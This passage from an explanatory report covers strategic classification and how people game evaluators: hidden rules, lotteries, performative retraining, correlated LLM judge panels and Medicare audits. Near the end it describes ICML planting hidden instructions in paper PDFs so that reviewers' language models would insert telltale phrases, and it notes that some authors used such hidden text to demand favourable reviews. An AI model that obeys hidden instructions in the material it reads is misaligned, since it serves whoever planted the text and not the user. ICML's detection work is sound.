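Even a rule built on well-chosen inputs is easier to game if submitters know it and it never changes. An evaluator can therefore hide the rule, decide partly at random, or keep refitting the rule as people adapt. Theorists have studied all three closely, but hardly anyone has tested them on real submitters.

### When hiding the rule backfires

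The basic model of strategic classification assumes that submitters know the rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study an evaluator that hides its rule, so submitters have to infer it from other people's results. They define the "price of opacity" as the evaluator's error rate when the rule is hidden minus its error rate when the same rule is published, so a positive price means that secrecy makes the evaluator less accurate.

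In the earlier example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, people who start at 0.6 or above qualify, and anyone will raise their input by up to 0.2 to pass. Suppose everyone's guess at a hidden cutoff is wrong by 0.05.

| Actual cutoff | What submitters believe | Who passes | Wrong decisions | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 (published) | Everyone above 0.6 | 0% | |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | Everyone above 0.8 | 20% | +20 points |
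| 0.8 | 0.85 | Everyone above 0.65 | 5% | +5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (published) | Everyone above 0.4 | 20% | |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | Everyone above 0.6 | 0% | −20 points |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | Everyone above 0.45 | 15% | −5 points |

A cutoff of 0.8 works only if qualified people know what it is. If they think it is 0.75, some raise their scores only that far and fail. Those already between 0.75 and 0.8 also fail, because they think they have passed. Half of the qualified people are rejected because their guess was off by 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.6, qualified people pass whatever they guess, and wrong guesses cause only unqualified people to fail.

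Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy of this kind can only turn acceptances into rejections. It therefore helps an evaluator whose rule would be too lenient if published, and tends to hurt one that has already raised its cutoff to allow for gaming. Secrecy is certain to increase errors if the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

They also simulated the effect with data on 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper. Each applicant learned about the rule from a sample of other people's results. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. One simulated applicant would have received a loan without changing anything, but nearly everyone she knew had failed to get one, so she misjudged the rule,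 altered her application and lost the loan. People with few contacts are especially likely to make such mistakes. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which groups with unequal access to past results end up with unequal outcomes.

Secrecy may also lead to more mistakes when the evaluator makes decisions repeatedly. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who can't see the current rule respond to an average of past ones. The evaluator's worst-case number of mistakes is then several times higher than with a published rule, because people are still reacting to rules it has dropped.

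By contrast, hidden rules predicted better than published ones in the Kenyan phone experiment, the closest thing to field evidence. But the participants probably had little chance to learn from one another. Secrecy may work well at first and then less well as partial and unequal knowledge of the rule spreads, but nobody has studied a hidden rule for long enough to find out.

### Announcing several possible rules

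An evaluator can also publish part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies evaluators that announce a set of possible rules and privately choose one. Its example is a company that tells applicants that a coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms.

Suppose passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and learning either topic from scratch takes effort equivalent to 0.6. If the company names the topic, learning it is worthwhile for everyone. If it names both, an applicant who knows neither would need 1.2 of effort to be sure of passing and gives up, while one who already knows both has nothing to learn.

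Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people act only if they can be certain of passing. In that case, some ambiguity can make the evaluator more accurate than either full disclosure or full secrecy. But for a given rule, announcing more possible rules alongside it never makes it easier for qualified people to guarantee a pass, and often makes it harder. An evaluator that could announce anything might name a rule and its opposite, which would leave people with no useful way to prepare. The model therefore includes a regulator that limits how much the announced rules may differ.

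### Hidden prompts and the right to an explanation

Hiding an AI evaluator's prompt, the instructions that tell the model how to score, is easy but gives little protection against gaming. Submitters can find out which wording scores highly by testing drafts on a similar model with their own prompt, since edits tuned to one model usually work on others too. A secret prompt may prevent crude tricks, such as copying the evaluator's exact criteria into the text, but it also hides those criteria from people who would have used them to improve.

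People who lose a job or a treatment because of an algorithm have a strong claim to know why. Without a reason, they can't correct a factual mistake, appeal effectively or improve where they fell short. Ghalme and colleagues note that the public still disputes how far this right extends, and that companies have been under little pressure to publish their models. Their result removes part of the conflict between this right and the evaluator's interests, since an evaluator with a positive price of opacity would also benefit from openness.

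Any remaining conflict between disclosing the rule and preventing gaming depends on the input. It does little harm to tell applicants that a job requires a particular certificate, because the certificate is hard to fake, but telling authors that assertive claims of novelty raise their score invites gaming. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for inputs that an evaluator should give little weight anyway.

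A single explanation reveals little about the rule, but people can learn more by pooling many of them. In Germany, volunteers collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

### Deciding partly by lottery

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that an evaluator can discourage gaming by adding randomness to its acceptance decisions. Suppose half of the submitters are qualified and have an input of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have an input of 1. Passing is worth 1, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the evaluator accepts only people with a 2, the unqualified submitters all move to 2 and are accepted, so half of its decisions are wrong. Half are also wrong if it accepts everybody or nobody.

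Now suppose it accepts everyone with a 2 and, by lottery, half of the people with a 1. Moving to 2 raises a person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, which is worth 0.5 and costs 0.5, so nobody has a reason to move. The evaluator still accepts half of the unqualified people, but that is a quarter of all submitters, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

Nobody gains by gaming if the chance of acceptance rises no faster than the cost of gaming. In the example with evenly spread inputs and a cost of 2 per unit, the best fixed cutoff was 1.0, which got 10% of decisions wrong and made qualified people spend an average of 0.40 each. If the evaluator instead raised the chance of acceptance steadily from 0% at an input of 0.35 to 100% at 0.85, it would get 12.5% of decisions wrong, but nobody would spend anything on gaming.

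Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, if the evaluator counts both its own mistakes and qualified people's spending as losses, a rule under which nobody games is optimal. An evaluator that counts only its mistakes can gain less. Geary and Gouk prove in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) that the best randomised rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed one, and sometimes more accurate.

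These results are discouraging for AI evaluation because rewriting text is so cheap. If a rewrite costs $0.25, as in Baumann and colleagues' experiment, and acceptance is worth $100 to the author, a lottery removes the incentive to rewrite only if rewriting raises the chance of acceptance by no more than a quarter of a percentage point. The score would then barely affect who is accepted. Randomness is more useful when gaming takes real effort.

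A lottery is also hard to maintain. Once nobody games, the evaluator knows everyone's true input and could make fewer mistakes by dropping the lottery and accepting exactly the qualified people. Submitters who foresee this will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that the evaluator has this incentive whenever a lottery beats every fixed rule. Laws may also require evaluators to treat identical applicants equally. Having many evaluators weakens the deterrent too, because someone with a 50% chance at each of five employers has a 97% chance of at least one acceptance if the lotteries are independent.

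Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the inputs instead. An evaluator that sees only a noisy version of each input can apply a fixed cutoff and still leave people uncertain whether gaming will be worthwhile. The evaluator can't remove that uncertainty later, because it never receives the exact information. In one of their examples, noise also made the rule equally accurate for two groups, one of which found gaming harder than the other. At some levels of difficulty, it made the rule more accurate overall.

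### Drawing the test at random

An evaluator can also choose at random what to test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI developers, who are themselves submitters when someone ranks their models on a set of tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set, a developer will train for those tasks and neglect others that matter to users. Its models do improve, but on too narrow a range of tasks. The developer may know about useful tasks that the evaluator has never thought of, and a fixed set gives it no reason to work on them.

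Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps its list secret and scores each model on one task drawn from it at random. The developer's best strategy is then to do well on average across all the tasks it thinks might be on the list. Truong and colleagues prove that users lose little as a result if the developer's beliefs about the test are close to what users need. But a developer that correctly guesses a narrow list has no reason to train broadly.

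A single task makes for a very noisy ranking, though, and drawing more tasks reveals the list faster. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the loss that rises with the number of tasks the developer has seen. The limit stops being informative once that number reaches a third of all the tasks that exist, because by then it exceeds the largest loss possible. With 400 tasks in total, the trade-off looks like this:

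| Tasks drawn per round | Noise in the score, compared with one task | Rounds until the guarantee runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 133 |
| 4 | 50% | 33 |
| 16 | 25% | 8 |

Truong and colleagues use a simulation built from 48 AI models' answers to exam questions to support the claim that developers will exploit what they learn, which an upper limit can't show. The loss grew from round to round, and grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. When the evaluator kept adding tasks in areas it had neglected, the loss peaked and then fell. Revealing many tasks and rarely updating the list was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues say many public rankings do both.

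An employer could use the same idea in a skills test by drawing questions from a large bank and replacing them regularly. It doesn't work for a CV or a paper, because the submitter decides what to present.

### Where retraining settles

Most operators deal with gaming by refitting the rule to recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse the effects of this refitting in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction "performative" if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

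Let D(θ) be the data that appear once rule θ is in use. An optimal point is the rule that makes the smallest error on the data it gives rise to. A stable point is a rule θ that no other rule beats on D(θ), so refitting on that data leaves it unchanged. In the earlier calculation of how much weight to give a manipulable input, 0.68 was the stable point and 0.59 the optimal one.

The two can be far apart. In the earlier example with a gaming cost of 5, suppose the evaluator starts with a cutoff of 0.6. Everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 moves up to 0.6. Data on who was really qualified then shows many unqualified people at 0.6, so the evaluator raises the cutoff to just above that score. People move up to the new cutoff, and the evaluator raises it again.

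Refitting stops at 0.7. The people bunched there started between 0.5 and 0.7, and half of them are qualified, so a cutoff just above 0.7 would reject as many qualified people as unqualified ones. At 0.7, everyone who needs to game the rule and is able to does so, and 10% of decisions are wrong. A cutoff of 0.8 would produce no mistakes, but the data don't show this. The evaluator would have to predict that the qualified half of the group would move up to 0.8 while the unqualified half gave up.

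Without a cutoff, retraining can settle into a state where everyone games the evaluator. Suppose all authors use software that adds one point to their paper's score. The evaluator learns to subtract a point and is as accurate as before, but any author who stops using the software now scores a point too low.

Refitting may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data shift when the rule changes, and γ and β describe the shape of the function that measures error. Each refit then changes the rule by at most εβ/γ times as much as the one before. If that ratio is 0.5, the changes at least halve each time. If it is 1 or more, the rule can swing back and forth forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, gives the same condition and notes that convergence isn't guaranteed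 without it.

The same theory puts an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal points, and this bound also grows with ε. Retraining is therefore safest where people barely respond to the rule. Cheap rewriting tools probably make ε larger. The theorem doesn't cover plain accept-or-reject cutoffs either, because their error jumps when a person crosses the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but they simulated the borrowers' responses.

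### Who adapts faster

The relative speed of the two sides also matters, because the slower side in effect moves first and the faster side responds. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, they have to consider how it will react to the new messages.

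Zrnic and colleagues show that both sides can be better off when the evaluator adapts faster than the submitters. In one of their examples, submitters can inflate an input by up to 2 units. A slow evaluator expects the full 2 units and gives the input a weight of only 0.2, so submitters gain 0.4. With a fast evaluator, submitters know that more inflation will lower the weight, so they inflate by only 1 unit. The input then gets a weight of 0.5, and they gain 0.5. The evaluator's avoidable error falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

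The example assumes that everyone inflates by the same amount, that the evaluator's formula has no constant term that could subtract it, and that the submitters act as one. These assumptions often fail. One author among thousands has no reason to hold back, because one paper won't change the retrained rule. Coordinated groups do sometimes anticipate an algorithm's reaction. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to trigger higher fares. A company whose coding software serves hundreds of hospitals might be able to do something similar.

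Most evaluators adapt more slowly than the people and organisations they judge. Medicare revises its hospital rates once a year, but hospitals began to respond to the 2008 reform within weeks, and an author can rehearse for an evaluator in an evening. Retraining an AI screener every night wouldn't reverse this, because the employer needs months to learn which hires turned out well.

### Calibrating on submissions that already fit the evaluator

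An operator that can't wait may treat the evaluator's own past decisions as the truth, which hides gaming completely. With a published cutoff of 0.6 in the example, a fifth of decisions are wrong, but the measured error is zero if the operator counts everyone who passed as qualified.

Human ratings are safer, but they go out of date. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search and question-answering systems, explains how. Researchers first confirm that an AI judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the judge, or something like it, into their systems, which improves them. But once most systems have the judge's preferences built in, its scores partly measure how closely a system matches the judge, and the original check no longer applies.

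Similarly, an AI reviewer that agreed with human reviewers on papers from 2024 may agree less on papers whose authors revised them with an AI reviewer. The essay recommends comparing the AI reviewer's ratings with human ratings of current submissions in every round. It argues that developers can build any automated safeguard into their own systems, but not fresh human judgement. This is plausible, though the essay includes no measurements of how quickly agreement declines.

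### Panels of several models

Averaging the scores of a panel of models only partly protects against a submitter who tunes a text to one of them, because the models tend to make similar mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, edits raised the score by 1.42 points with the model they were tuned to and by 0.88 with others. If those averages held for a panel of nine that included the first model, its average score would rise by about 0.94. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, it would rise by only about 0.16.

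Research on models' ordinary mistakes supports this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 questions φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. However many similar models the panel had, it could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

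The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas nine models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A panel can still protect against choosing a bad model, since an operator may not know in advance which one is best. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent models would have achieved.

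Choosing more varied models helps less than expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten freely downloadable models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so panels may become less diverse as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

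These studies measured mistakes on ordinary material, and nobody has run a comparable test with submitters who try out versions on every panel member. If rewording affects the models' scores with the same correlation as their errors, 0.39, picking the best of ten versions would gain roughly 2.1 points with a panel of nine, compared with 3.1 with a single evaluator in the earlier calculation. With nine independent models, it would gain only about 1.0. The submitter would also have to pay for nine times as many trial scores, but at current prices that is a small obstacle.

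## Audits, penalties and what they cost

Secret rules, lotteries and panels make gaming less likely to succeed, but a submitter who tries it and fails usually loses nothing. An audit can add a penalty. The auditor checks a submission against other evidence, such as a patient's medical record. If the two don't match, the submitter has to give back the gain and perhaps pay a fine.

### How large a fine has to be

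Suppose gaming a claim brings a gain of g. An auditor checks each claim with probability p and always recognises gaming, and the submitter then repays g and pays a fine F. On average, gaming brings in

(1 − p)g − pF

which is zero or less when

F ≥ g(1 − p)/p

In the pneumonia example, an extra diagnosis was worth $3,500 to the hospital. If Medicare audits 2% of claims and the hospital only has to repay the money when caught, it keeps $3,430 on average, so the audits deter almost nothing. To remove the incentive, Medicare would have to charge a fine of at least $171,500 on top of repayment, or 49 times the gain.

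| Share of claims audited | Average gain if the hospital only repays | Fine needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3,430 | $171,500 |
| 10% | $3,150 | $31,500 |
| 25% | $2,625 | $10,500 |
| 50% | $1,750 | $3,500 |

A fine of $171,500 for one line on a claim would be hard to defend, especially since the line might be an honest mistake. Extrapolation lets auditors avoid such a large fine. They check a random sample of claims, calculate the average overpayment, and demand that amount for every claim the hospital filed.

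Suppose a hospital files 10,000 claims and puts a false diagnosis worth $3,500 on 1,000 of them, gaining $3.5 million. A random sample of 200 claims will contain about 20 false ones. If the hospital repays only those, it returns about $70,000 and keeps about 98% of the money. But if the auditor applies the sample's average overpayment of $350 to all 10,000 claims, the hospital owes the full $3.5 million. Each false claim in the sample then costs it $175,000, the same as a $3,500 repayment plus a $171,500 fine.

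Extrapolation therefore deters as much as the fine would, while taking back roughly what the hospital wrongly received. But a sample of 200 is small, so the demand could by chance be $1 million too high or too low. And if the payer audits only one hospital in ten, a hospital that games the evaluator still keeps 90% of its gain on average. Extrapolation also doesn't work against a job applicant, because there is only one CV to check.

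### Whom to audit

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) study an agency that scores people partly on what they report about themselves, for example to allocate housing to homeless people. Without audits, the only fixed scoring rule that gives nobody a reason to lie is one that ignores these reports.

If the agency can run only a limited number of audits and helps everyone who scores above a cutoff, its best policy is to check, with equal probability, everyone who could have gained by lying. It should skip people whose verified information already guarantees them help, and always check reports that can't be true. Lying takes no effort or money in this model, so if the agency checked one kind of lie less often than the others, people would tell that one.

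If an agency has k places to give out, can carry out B audits, and sets the fine at c times the value of a place, the deterrence condition becomes (1 + c) × B/k ≥ 1. Nobody gains by lying when this holds. With 100 places and 20 audits, the fine has to be at least four times the value of a place. The policy is simple to describe, but working out who could have gained by lying can be computationally hard.

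*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) allows some inputs to be harder to fake than others. In its example, a rejected applicant can pass by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, inflating reported income, at 0.3, or inflating reported assets, at 0.2. Getting caught faking leaves the applicant 2 worse off than passing. If audits detect 5% of fakes, inflating assets costs 0.3 including the risk of getting caught, so the applicant does that. If audits detect 40%, inflating assets costs 1.0 and inflating income costs 1.1, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The higher detection rate leads the applicant to improve rather than fake, even though the scoring rule and the direct cost of faking stay the same.

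Auditing gives an evaluator an alternative to reducing the weight of an input that is useful but easy to fake, but it has to audit every such input. If it checks only an applicant's assets, for example, the applicant will inflate their income. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that dividing a fixed audit budget among many inputs is NP-hard when people can choose between several ways of faking. Audits lead people to improve only if improving is not too hard for them. Otherwise, audits drive them away. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti summarise later work in which an agency can do better by spending part of its audit budget on helping people to improve.

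### Medicare's recovery audits

Medicare has audited hospitals on a large scale since 2009 through private firms, each of which covers one region and keeps 9–12.5% of the money it recovers. In 2011, Medicare allowed these firms to reclaim payments for unnecessary hospital stays. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) examines the results of these audits, which check whether the patient needed to stay in hospital rather than whether the hospital coded the diagnosis accurately.

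Some firms audited far more than others. Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other but on opposite sides of a border between two firms' regions. One hospital in Oklahoma had an audit rate of 1.44%, while its neighbours across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42%. Auditors might have targeted hospitals that were already changing, so Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rates of other hospitals in the same state.

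For each extra percentage point of admissions audited in 2011, hospitals admitted 1.9% fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Most of the reduction was in stays of two days or less. Medicare saved $24–29 for every dollar it spent on the audits, and 72–89% of the savings came from avoided admissions. The rest was money reclaimed from hospitals. The ranges depend on how much of that money Medicare kept, because in 2014 it offered to return part of it to hospitals that dropped their appeals. The reclaimed money alone came to about $3–8 per dollar spent. Policymakers counted only this money when they judged the programme, so they greatly underestimated its value.

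Patients do not seem to have suffered. Under a 2013 rule, these auditors could not challenge a stay that crossed two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay that long than those who arrived just before, so they were riskier for hospitals to admit. Florida hospitals began to admit fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight, up to 25% fewer among those of medium severity, and mostly kept them under observation instead. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This is a rough measure of health, but a less reliable analysis of Medicare data also found no increase in deaths.

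Hospitals spent $178–218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-off expense in 2011, when many hospitals trained staff or bought software that checks whether an admission meets Medicare's rules. Admissions stayed lower even after Medicare scaled back the audits.

At the programme's peak, the firms audited only 4% of admissions, and hospitals paid no fine on top of repayment. Audits could still deter hospitals because a hospital that loses the payment for an admission has already paid for the treatment. Suppose it receives $7,000 for a stay that costs $6,500. It makes $500 if it keeps the payment and loses $6,500 if an auditor reclaims it, so the stay loses money on average once the risk of that exceeds about 7%. The firms chose claims they thought were wrong, so the risk for a doubtful stay was probably well above 4%. Shi also thinks many of the unnecessary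 admissions were mistakes, which the new software helped hospitals avoid.

The return of $24–29 is good evidence that audits can deter waste. Audits of coding would probably achieve much less without fines or extrapolation, because adding a diagnosis to a claim costs a hospital almost nothing, so it loses almost nothing if it has to remove it.

### Did the audits reduce upcoding too?

Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022), in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, studied how the same audit programme affected coding. Medicare had introduced it in some states before others, which provided a natural experiment. In an earlier version of the study, they found that hospitals reported more complex patients after adopting systems for doctors to enter orders electronically, and that the audits reduced the reported complexity. The Bauer College of Business, where Pavlou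 worked, puts the inflated payments at about $1 billion a year.

In *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?*, Lin and Joiner, who had worked with Gowrisankaran on hospitals' coding, report little correlation between hospitals' adoption of electronic records and the overpayments that auditors found. According to UMass Amherst, Lin believes the technology helps hospitals collect money they are entitled to.

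The two results are compatible. An auditor who compares a claim with the patient's chart will object to a diagnosis the chart doesn't support. But if a hospital records malnutrition wherever the criteria allow and treats nobody differently, the chart supports the code and the auditor finds no overpayment. Lin and Joiner's result is therefore evidence against false coding, but not against gaming within the rules. The reduction that Ganju and colleagues found isn't necessarily a reduction in gaming either, because a hospital that fears an audit may also stop recording illnesses that are real but poorly documented.

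### The dispute over Medicare Advantage audits

Private Medicare insurers face a separate audit called risk adjustment data validation. CMS chooses some of an insurer's members and asks for medical records to support the diagnoses that raised their risk scores. For each diagnosis, the insurer must supply at least one valid record of a face-to-face visit. If it can't, it must return the extra payment it received for that diagnosis.

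In 2023, CMS issued a rule that allowed it to extrapolate from these samples, beginning with payments for 2018. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025) reports that the rule also removed an adjustment that would have accounted for errors in traditional Medicare's records. Healthcare Dive reports that the government expected to recover about $4.7 billion over ten years.

The insurer Humana sued, and on 25 September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. Judge Reed O'Connor found that the government had not given the public a proper chance to comment on it. Because the defect was procedural, CMS could reissue the rule after proper consultation, but the government appealed in November instead. It filed its final written argument, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for Appellants* (2026), in June, and the appeal was still pending at the end of August.

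CMS has continued auditing in the meantime, using the process described in its *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026). Two statistical models predict which members' risk scores would fall most in an audit. CMS takes the members in the top quarter nationally, excludes some groups, such as people in hospice care, and draws a random sample of up to 200 from each insurer's contract. Up to three coders review each record.

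For now, CMS will collect only the overpayments it finds in the sample, but it reserves the right to extrapolate later if the courts allow it. Without extrapolation, if CMS samples 200 of 50,000 eligible members in a large contract, the insurer will repay on average 0.4% of the overpayments it received for them. The law firm Mintz (2025) asked whether such audits are worth the government's money, and the direct recoveries may well not cover the cost.

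Even extrapolation would apply only to the members the models had selected. This focuses effort on the largest suspected errors, but it departs from Estornell and colleagues' advice to check every case where lying could have brought a gain. An insurer that worked out how the models select members could add diagnoses to those unlikely to be selected. CMS has, however, widened the group it samples from. For 2018 and 2019 it sampled only from the top tenth, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026).

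CMS also wants to audit faster. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract every year, hire 2,000 coders, give them AI tools and finish all audits for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. After insurers protested, it gave them five months to find their records instead of the three it had wanted, according to *CMS update*, a report from RISE, which organises health insurance conferences. CMS also promised that certified human coders would make every decision that could lead to a demand for money. It missed its deadline. The audits for 2020 began only in March 2026, and insurers have until February 2027 to send in records for 2024.

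Delays like this weaken deterrence because an insurer can use the money for years before repaying any of it. The larger limitation is that the audits test only whether a record supports a diagnosis. The $4.7 billion that CMS expected over ten years comes to $470 million a year, about 2% of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding in 2026. CMS made the estimate when it audited few contracts, and the figure excludes any deterrent effect. Even so, the gap suggests that most of the extra coding would pass an audit.

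The health department's inspector general also audits these insurers. It found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at two plans, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026).

### Insiders and the Kaiser settlement

In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which combines an insurer with groups of doctors, agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had submitted invalid diagnoses from 2009 to 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes allegations that Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet reported, then pressed doctors to add them to the records of past visits, sometimes more than a year after the visit. The department also alleged that Kaiser linked bonuses to targets it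 set for doctors and clinics, and that its own doctors and compliance office had raised concerns. The settlement is not a finding that Kaiser broke the law.

In the Medicare Advantage fraud case that Kaiser Permanente settled for $556 million, the Justice Department's complaint was often that a diagnosis had nothing to do with the patient's visit, so some of the illnesses may well have been real. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* instead summarises the allegation as billing for conditions that patients didn't have.

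An auditor who only compared codes with charts might have missed the scheme, because the doctors had changed the charts to match. Two former employees exposed it, and they will receive $95 million of the settlement. Insiders can testify about what a company intended, which an auditor usually can't see in a chart. But their lawsuits are slow, and the first of the two in this case dates from 2013.

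Penalties can be large. In August 2026, The Villages Health, a Florida medical group that Humana had bought the year before, agreed to pay $542 million. Parduhn (2026), in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*, reports that the Justice Department accused the group of creating fake diagnosis codes for four years. Neither settlement shows that the fraud was unprofitable, because that depends on how much the companies gained and how many others escape penalties.

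### How ICML caught reviewers using AI

Academic conferences cannot fine anyone, but they can reject papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learning conference ICML did this in 2026. ICML caught reviewers rather than authors, but its method shows what a successful audit of AI use requires.

ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two policies, one that allowed language models for some purposes and one that banned them entirely. It did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred to use AI, and everyone under the ban had agreed to it. ICML warned in its *LLM Policy* that anyone who broke the rules could have their own papers rejected.

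The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper for any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives more than ten billion possible pairs, so a person would almost never use the right two by chance. In tests, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Some authors have used the same trick to demand favourable reviews.

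ICML's audit caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML requires many authors to review other papers in return for submitting their own, and 398 of those caught were reviewing under this rule. ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. A person checked every case, and the organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

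For most of the review period, the method was public knowledge and easy to evade. A reviewer could remove the instruction, rewrite the AI's text or type out the paper's main points instead of uploading the file. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they probably caught only the most careless reviewers. The true number of violations is therefore unknown, and the study can't show how many reviewers the threat deterred.

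In principle, a penalty like this could deter cheating even when the risk of detection is low. If a reviewer saves five hours by using AI but would lose a paper that took 500 hours to write, a 1% chance of detection cancels the expected gain. But the penalty also punishes co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review.

### Why legitimate rewriting is hard to audit

ICML could prove a violation because its reviewers had made a clear promise, and the hidden phrases left evidence when reviewers broke it. An author who has a language model rewrite an abstract until its score rises has usually made no such promise and broken no rule, and every sentence in the abstract may be true. Calling two datasets "complementary data regimes", for example, is not false.

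Auditors can check facts. An employer can confirm a degree, ask an applicant to repeat part of a test in person, or search a CV for hidden white text. A conference can look up references and ask authors for their code. ICLR penalises authors who invent data or make false claims, and it warns that careless use of language models often leads to invented references. References are good targets for an audit because an honest author can easily show that they exist.

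ICLR also rejects papers that use language models extensively without disclosing it, but an author who discloses rewriting a paper with a model can still benefit from the changes. Enforcement is uncertain too, because text that looks machine-written doesn't prove how an author used a model. The admissions officers who tried to recognise AI-written essays also suspected many human writers.

Medical records may become harder to audit for a similar reason. Chart audits work because the chart is separate evidence about the patient. If one AI tool drafts the chart and another picks diagnoses from it, the diagnoses will match the chart even when both overstate the illness. An auditor then has to check whether the patient met the clinical criteria, using evidence the software did not produce, such as a laboratory result or a second examination. The obstetrician who reviewed anaemia diagnoses for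 a Blue Cross insurer did this, but such reviews take an expert's time and leave more room for disagreement.

### False accusations

Strong penalties make auditors' mistakes expensive. Suppose an honest hospital files 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 include a real complication worth $3,500. A sample of 200 will contain about 20 of these. If the auditor wrongly rejects one, the hospital loses $3,500 under simple repayment, but $175,000 under either the fine from the first example or extrapolation. Any method that makes a 2% audit rate deter gaming also multiplies the loss from each false accusation by 50.

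Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an evaluator can deter gaming equally well with many audits and mild penalties or with few audits and harsh ones, because people who consider gaming care only about the chance of getting caught multiplied by what they would lose. Audits cost the evaluator money, so if it loses nothing when it accuses innocent people, it will choose harsh penalties and as few audits as possible.

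Someone who also counted the harm to innocent people would choose more audits and milder penalties. In the main example, when gaming becomes more profitable, the right response is to audit more and leave the penalty unchanged. But once there are enough audits to make gaming unprofitable, further audits deter nobody and only catch honest people by mistake, adding to the burden that a strict rule already places on people who qualify.

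### Automated denials and automated appeals

AI could make checking so cheap that an evaluator no longer needs to sample. Some health insurers already use models to automatically lower bills for complex visits, a practice known as downcoding. If a model checks every claim, no fine is necessary. But the model usually relies only on the bill and the doctor's notes, so it can be wrong about a patient who needed a long visit.

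The doctor will appeal only if it is worth the effort. Suppose an insurer's software takes $50 off each of 1,000 bills, and 700 of those cuts are correct. If an appeal takes $60 of staff time, the clinic won't appeal any of them, and the insurer keeps $15,000 that it owes. If a language model can draft an appeal for $1, the clinic will appeal any cut where it has more than a 2% chance of success, which could be all 1,000. In that case the clinic recovers the money it is owed, but the insurer also receives 700 unjustified appeals, which gives it a strong reason to have another model read them.

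An appeal used to be a sign that a doctor felt strongly enough about a case to spend time on it. Automated appeals don't carry that information, just as tailored proposals on Freelancer.com became uninformative once they were automated. Both sides then pay for software, and the outcome depends on both how ill the patient was and whose software is better. Requiring a person to review each rejected claim would prevent some mistakes but bring back much of the cost that automation saved.

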